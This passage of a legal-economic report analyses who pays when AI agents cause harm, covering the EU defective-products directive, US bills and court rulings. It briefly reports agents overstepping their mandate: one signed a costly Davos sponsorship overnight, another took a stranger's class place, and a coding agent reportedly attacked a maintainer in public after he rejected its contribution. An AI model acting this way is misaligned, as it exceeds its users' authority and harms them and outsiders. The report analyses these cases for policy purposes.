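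The dial experiment points to a weakness in any rule that makes users liable only for what they explicitly ordered. Under such a rule, the heating-firm owner would face less legal risk if she told her agent to collect overdue bills as fast as possible than if she told it to threaten customers, even if she expected the same result. Under strict liability, giving the vaguer instruction would not reduce her liability.

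Personal stakes can make people delegate less or more. Irlenbusch's survey of economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 includes examples of both. In an experiment by Allen and Choudhury, experienced workers resisted algorithmic advice more because they felt accountable for its mistakes. In another, by Greiner and colleagues, people relied on such advice more when their pay depended on their performance. A liable user might likewise grant an agent more autonomy if she thought it made fewer mistakes than she did.

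### An experiment on liability itself

None of those studies changed whether the user or the developer paid for harm. The closest experiment, *AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024), varied how an AI provider, a producer and a consumer shared liability for a risky device. Consumers did more to control the risk of a semi-autonomous device when they were liable, and liability reduced misbehaviour by the provider and the producer. These results support the prediction that each party takes more care when it has to pay for harm.

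In an experiment on buying and controlling a device, consumers were less inclined to buy a fully autonomous one, over which they had no control. Boun My and colleagues conclude that producer liability is important for consumers' confidence in such a device. The experiment didn't measure which tasks people give a software agent or how well they read its work over time. No published experiment seems to have assigned an agent's losses to users or developers and measured those choices.

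Such an experiment could give people a working agent and a stack of invoices, a few with planted errors. Every error that got through would cost another participant money. The researchers would randomly decide whether the user, the developer, both or neither had to repay it. They would record how many invoices each user delegated, which permissions she chose and how many errors she caught.

An experiment could plant one error per person and compare how often users catch it under each liability rule. If users without liability caught 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, about 530 people under each rule would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Sessions would have to be long enough for people to tire of checking. Telling only some users the agent's true error rate would help separate the effect of liability from the effect of trusting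 the agent too much. Other participants could play the developer and decide how much of their own earnings to spend on a more accurate agent.

As with medical software and clinics, a developer could also promise a random half of its real customers that it would pay for harm to outsiders, then compare the permissions the two groups set. It would have to tell the other half clearly that they were liable, since many may already assume that the AI company pays.

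## Who is liable for an AI agent's harm under current law, and what incentives follow?

Many people in those surveys expected the company that built an AI agent to pay for its mistakes. The law sometimes requires this, but much depends on the kind of loss. The neighbour with the burnt flat has several possible claims, more than the workshop that waited for its money.

### The European Union's new rules for developers

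The biggest change is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless. AI software counts as a product even when customers only use it online, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. The directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

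According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026, and member states have until December 9 to write them into national law. By August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally cannot use the directive against a private company, so the old rules will last longer there.

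Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, so agents already on sale may not stay under the old ones for long. An update that let an email agent start making payments would probably qualify if it added a risk that the developer had not originally assessed.

Liability under the directive is narrower than the strict liability in the models, because the victim has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. Buiten and colleagues mention that some lawyers therefore regarded the 1985 version as a fault-based rule.

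How courts interpret "defect" will affect how much developers invest in safety. In the earlier testing example, standard testing left $12 of expected harm per task, and a $3 research project would have cut that to $4. If every harmful mistake counts as a defect, the developer pays for the harm, so it saves money by funding the project. If courts accept some failure rate as normal and the agent meets it, victims bear the cost and the developer has no reason to fund the project.

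Buiten and colleagues wanted lawmakers to define an acceptable failure rate and apply it to all copies of a system together, because even a well-made AI will sometimes cause harm. The directive sets no such rate, and its preamble supports a stricter reading, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

The directive also limits how far a developer can rely on users to pay attention. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses in concentration. If an agent asks the owner to approve 200 messages a day, its developer should expect her to miss some. If a defect and the owner's carelessness together cause the fire, the neighbour can still recover the whole loss from the developer, which can then try to recover part of it from the owner.

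Under the residual rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, a careless owner would pay instead. The models therefore predict that the European rule will lead developers to invest in safety and perhaps restrict autonomy. They also predict that owners will monitor less than under the residual rule, because victims have less reason to sue owners.

Victims also get help proving their claims. If a developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm, without explaining how the AI works. These rules should increase the share of harm that developers pay for and give them a reason to keep good records.

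A developer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although Finland will continue to exclude this defence. The defence depends on what was discoverable, not on what the developer knew, so avoiding research into a risk protects a developer less than it might under negligence law.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost personal data. Property used only for business is excluded, so the neighbour could claim for her flat but not for an office. The directive also excludes purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination. If her home insurer pays for the repairs, it can take over her claim, which makes it more likely that someone will pursue the developer.

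### European users

The directive makes the heating-firm owner liable only if she substantially modifies the agent, and choosing ordinary settings would not count. Any other liability depends on national law, and mostly on whether she was at fault.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault-based claims against developers and users. As Herbosch describes the proposal, a victim who proved harm and fault would not have had to prove that the fault caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

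The withdrawal probably matters most for claims against users, since the product liability directive has its own presumptions against developers. Suppose victims of careless owners recover only 30% of their losses because the cause is hard to prove. In the earlier table of autonomy levels, an owner under a negligence rule keeps $62 at high autonomy (80 − 0.3 × 60) and $60 at medium, so she chooses high. If a presumption raised the recovered share to 50%, she would keep only $50 at high autonomy and would choose medium.

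### The United States

In the United States, state negligence and product liability law governs most cases about harm caused by AI agents, and courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind a companion chatbot that a teenager had used before his suicide. The judge allowed claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it expressed. If an agent gives bad advice about a boiler, a court could treat the advice as either a design defect or an expressed idea.

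California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault, so the law doesn't impose strict liability. The owner could not defend herself by saying that the agent wrote the boiler message by itself, but she could argue that she had supervised it reasonably. AB 316 therefore removes a possible legal advantage of granting more autonomy, but it doesn't give her a reason to delegate fewer tasks.

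Bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their AI, if the developers disclose how it works and where it fails.

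Based on the models, the AI LEAD Act would probably increase safety investment. The RISE Act would keep liability on professionals, giving them more reason to check the AI's work. Its disclosure requirement makes sense in Hay and Spier's model, where user liability leads to safe products only if buyers can see how safe the products are.

A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill came closer to residual developer liability. It would have made developers strictly liable to outsiders for harm that neither the user nor an intermediary intended or could reasonably have foreseen. Users would still have had a reason to prevent harm they should have foreseen.

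### What a company's agent tells people

The heating firm also uses its agent to talk to customers. The best-known ruling on that situation, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a discount after buying his ticket, although another page of its website made clear that he couldn't. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages.

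The customer's loss was purely financial. Negligence law often excludes such losses but makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on what a business tells them. The neighbour never read the agent's message, so she could not use this exception, but she would not need it because the fire damaged her property. The ruling in the customer's case doesn't bind other courts, but if they follow it, companies will have a reason to check what their agents tell customers or to limit the topics the agents cover.

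A Chinese court was more lenient towards a developer in a case reported in January 2026. A man had asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When he objected, the chatbot replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that a generative AI service is not a product, so the developer was liable only if it was at fault. The court found no fault, because the company had warned users about errors and used accepted methods to reduce them. It also ruled that a promise made by the chatbot did not bind the company.

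The ruling applies a negligence rule to developers. A developer can easily prove that it gave warnings and used standard accuracy methods, but the rule gives it little reason to fund safety research beyond those measures. Other Chinese courts need not follow the ruling, and they might treat an agent that helps burn down a flat differently from a chatbot that misinforms its own user.

### When an agent makes a deal

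An agent can also cost its user money by agreeing to a deal. *Acting with AI* recounts a case from early 2026 in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he paid almost €4,000 to attend.

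If a human assistant had made the deal, agency law would have decided whether Heyneman had to honour it. Under that law, a deal made on someone's behalf binds that person, called the principal, if he authorised it or if his own conduct gave the other side good reason to think he had.

Software is not a legal person, so American law does not treat an AI as a legal agent. Laws on electronic contracts treat it as a tool of the person who uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what it did.

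The Act sometimes lets a person cancel a deal if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's software and the software gave them no chance to correct it. It doesn't protect someone whose own software makes the mistake, so they have to rely on general contract law.

Contract liability differs from accident liability in two ways that affect incentives. A user can owe the full contract price even if he supervised the agent carefully, which resembles strict liability and gives him a strong reason to set a spending limit. The other party also chose to deal with the agent and could have asked for confirmation, whereas a neighbour harmed in an accident had no such opportunity.

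Suppose one in 100 large deals leaves a user $30,000 worse off because the agent misunderstood him. The expected loss is $300 per deal, and the other party could prevent it with a $10 phone call. If every deal binds the user, the other party has no reason to call.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law addressed this in its 2024 model law on automated contracting. Under one provision, a party cannot rely on an action by the other side's system if the party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. A sponsor who received an overnight promise of $31,000 from a stranger's AI would then have good reason to phone the stranger to confirm it. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

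### Whether less control should mean less liability

Some scholars have used agency law as a guide to who should pay for accidents. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees cause at work, but people who hire an independent contractor are usually not liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. *Acting with AI* compares a user who sets a general goal and leaves the methods to an AI with someone who hires a contractor. On this view, the user should not automatically be liable for harm caused by the AI's choice of methods, and the developer may be.

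*Governing AI Agents* points out the danger that a simple version of this rule would reward users for supervising less. The figures below come from the earlier autonomy example. In the last column, the owner pays for harm only if she controls how the agent works, which she does at low and medium autonomy.

| Autonomy | Owner keeps: no liability | Owner keeps: strict liability | Owner keeps: liable only if she controls the agent |
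|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 80 |

With no liability, the user gains $20 by moving from medium to high autonomy. If she is liable only when she controls the agent, she gains $35, so this rule encourages high autonomy more than having no liability does.

*Acting with AI* avoids part of this problem, because knowingly relaxing control would still count against the user. It would also require developers to make agents ask for confirmation before any action that is irreversible, affects outsiders or has significant legal or financial consequences. Courts could hold poor logs against the developer or the company running the agent if it controlled them. *Acting with AI* acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done.

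Another rule of agency law, which *Governing AI Agents* also discusses, may be more useful. It makes principals liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising their agents. Under a similar rule for AI, the owner could be liable for letting a general office agent answer questions about gas, even if she controlled none of its messages. Her duty of care would then cover the decision to grant the agent autonomy.

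This rule normally covers only foreseeable harm, and *Governing AI Agents* questions whether that limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. The paper also warns against copying the rule that holds specialists to a higher standard. If a gas-safety agent had to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose one, large developers might leave building it to companies with less money for safety.

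### How to divide responsibility

Buiten and colleagues favour shifting responsibility towards developers but would keep some liability on users, who choose where to use an AI and benefit from it.

They also considered treating any harm from a "fully autonomous" AI as a defect. They expected developers to respond by avoiding that label and writing long manuals on when users must monitor the system.

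Buiten and colleagues also show how damages could give two parties the right incentives when each party's care works only if the other is careful too. In their example, an accident costs €1 million. Its probability is 3% if both parties are careful and 5% if either is careless, so carelessness adds €20,000 of expected harm. If the parties split every loss evenly, each saves only €10,000 by being careful.

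Their alternative is to make each party pay only for the share of accidents that carelessness explains, which here is two-fifths. After an accident, each would pay €400,000 if the court found that the risk had been 5%, and nothing if it had been 3%. A careless party would then expect to pay 5% of €400,000, or €20,000, which equals the expected harm it adds. The two payments total €800,000, which is less than the victim's loss, but they would exceed it if carelessness explained more than half of accidents. The court would also have to know both probabilities, which it rarely could.

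Herbosch would give victims a claim against both the developer and the user. The user's duty of care would grow with her understanding of the agent's limits, which would give developers a reason to explain those limits. But a developer could respond with long lists of warnings that few users read. Courts would have to judge whether a warning helped the user decide what to delegate.

Herbosch also suggests two changes to how American courts apply existing law. The first is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes.

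The second is based on medical malpractice cases, in which some courts award damages in proportion to the chance that a doctor's mistake caused the harm. If there was a 40% chance that poor development caused the $150,000 fire, the developer would pay $60,000. Under the usual test, it would pay nothing at 40% and the full amount at 60%. Proportional damages would therefore give a developer a reason to be careful even if its carelessness is never the most likely explanation for a harm.

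The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for American states, would cover general-purpose AI models that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption to infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control. The developer of such a model would count as its manufacturer. If the model was defective, the victim could collect the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm.

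The bill defines a deployer to include anyone who uses such a model, so it would cover the heating-firm owner. If she couldn't pay for the fire, the neighbour could collect the full amount from the developer. The developer could then ask her for a contribution, but it could not enforce a contract requiring her to cover its liability under the bill. In Hay and Spier's ideal market, such contracts can put the loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The Institute replies that the companies signing them often have little ability to test the model or make it safer.

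Under the bill, courts would also consider whether people could realistically supervise the model. They would look for approval of individual actions in interactive systems and for ways to monitor and stop more autonomous ones. An approval button would not be enough to protect a developer if people could not use it properly under realistic conditions. The bill therefore gives developers a reason to make monitoring easier, whereas residual developer liability largely does not.

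But after a victim has been paid, the court still has to divide the loss among the defendants. In the invoice example, no fixed split led both the owner and the developer to take precautions. The bill avoids this problem only if courts don't charge a share to an owner who monitored the agent properly.

### Whether liability would suppress useful agents

Buiten and colleagues oppose making developers pay for every harm an AI causes, because developers aren't paid for the benefits to outsiders and might delay release until a product is nearly perfect, even if a good one would already help people. Herbosch has a similar concern, especially for new products whose users help improve later versions.

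The Future of Life Institute responds that only developers have full access to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is safe. European lawmakers expect clearer liability rules to encourage the use of AI, because businesses will know what they are liable for and victims will have the same protection as with other products. The medical device studies gave some support to both sides, since higher liability drove suppliers out of the implant market, while publicity about radiation accidents led to safer scanners.

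Governments could also encourage useful products by subsidising them instead of reducing liability. In the earlier example of customers' service records, each request the agent handled saved the owner $10, gave customers $8 of benefit and caused $15 of expected harm. If the developer could cut that harm to $10 by spending $3 per request, the total gain would be $5 per request. But a strictly liable owner and developer would together lose $3, so they would not use the agent for this work.

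If the law halved their liability, they would use the agent but skip the improvement, because spending $3 would save them only $2.50 in damages. The total gain would be $3. If they remained fully liable but received a subsidy of $8 per request, they would use the agent and also make the improvement, for the full gain of $5. Herbosch suggests subsidies or insurance schemes for this purpose, and Buiten and colleagues say that strict liability strengthens the case for public support of innovation. But a government would have to estimate the benefit to outsiders, and developers would have a reason to exaggerate it.

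### Losses and duties that remain unclear

American product liability law consistently excludes purely financial loss, as does the European directive. This is an obvious gap, because agents spend much of their time handling money and information. The workshop is partly protected, because the heating firm still owes it the money after paying the wrong company. The firm's owner may also owe interest, which gives her a further reason to check payments.

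Strangers have no such contract. An Australian's agent allegedly took someone else's place in a fitness class, and that person would probably struggle to recover anything. *Acting with AI* describes another case, from February 2026. A software maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, and the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him. Defamation law might help him, but the European directive would not cover damage to his reputation.

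Economists have partly defended the rule against recovering financial losses. William Bishop argued in 1982 that one person's financial loss is often another's gain, so the total harm may be smaller than the victim's loss. If the wrong company keeps the workshop's money, for instance, most of that money has only changed hands. But the workshop's staff go unpaid and people spend hours recovering the money. These are real losses, and a user or developer who ignores them will take too little care.

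The user's duty to monitor is also unclear. Buiten and colleagues warn that as AI systems become more autonomous, courts may not know how much supervision to require, and victims may be unable to prove that a user supervised too little. The European Union's AI Act requires users to arrange human oversight only of systems it classes as high-risk, which would not normally include a heating firm's office agent. In the models, owners grant too much autonomy when courts are lenient. When courts are unpredictable, owners favour precautions that are easy to prove.

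If the boiler fire involved neither a defect nor carelessness, the neighbour or her insurer would probably bear the loss in most of Europe and the United States. France might be an exception, because its law makes the person in control of a thing liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault. Lawyers disagree about whether software counts as a thing. If it does, a French owner has a reason to delegate fewer risky tasks than a German owner with the same agent.
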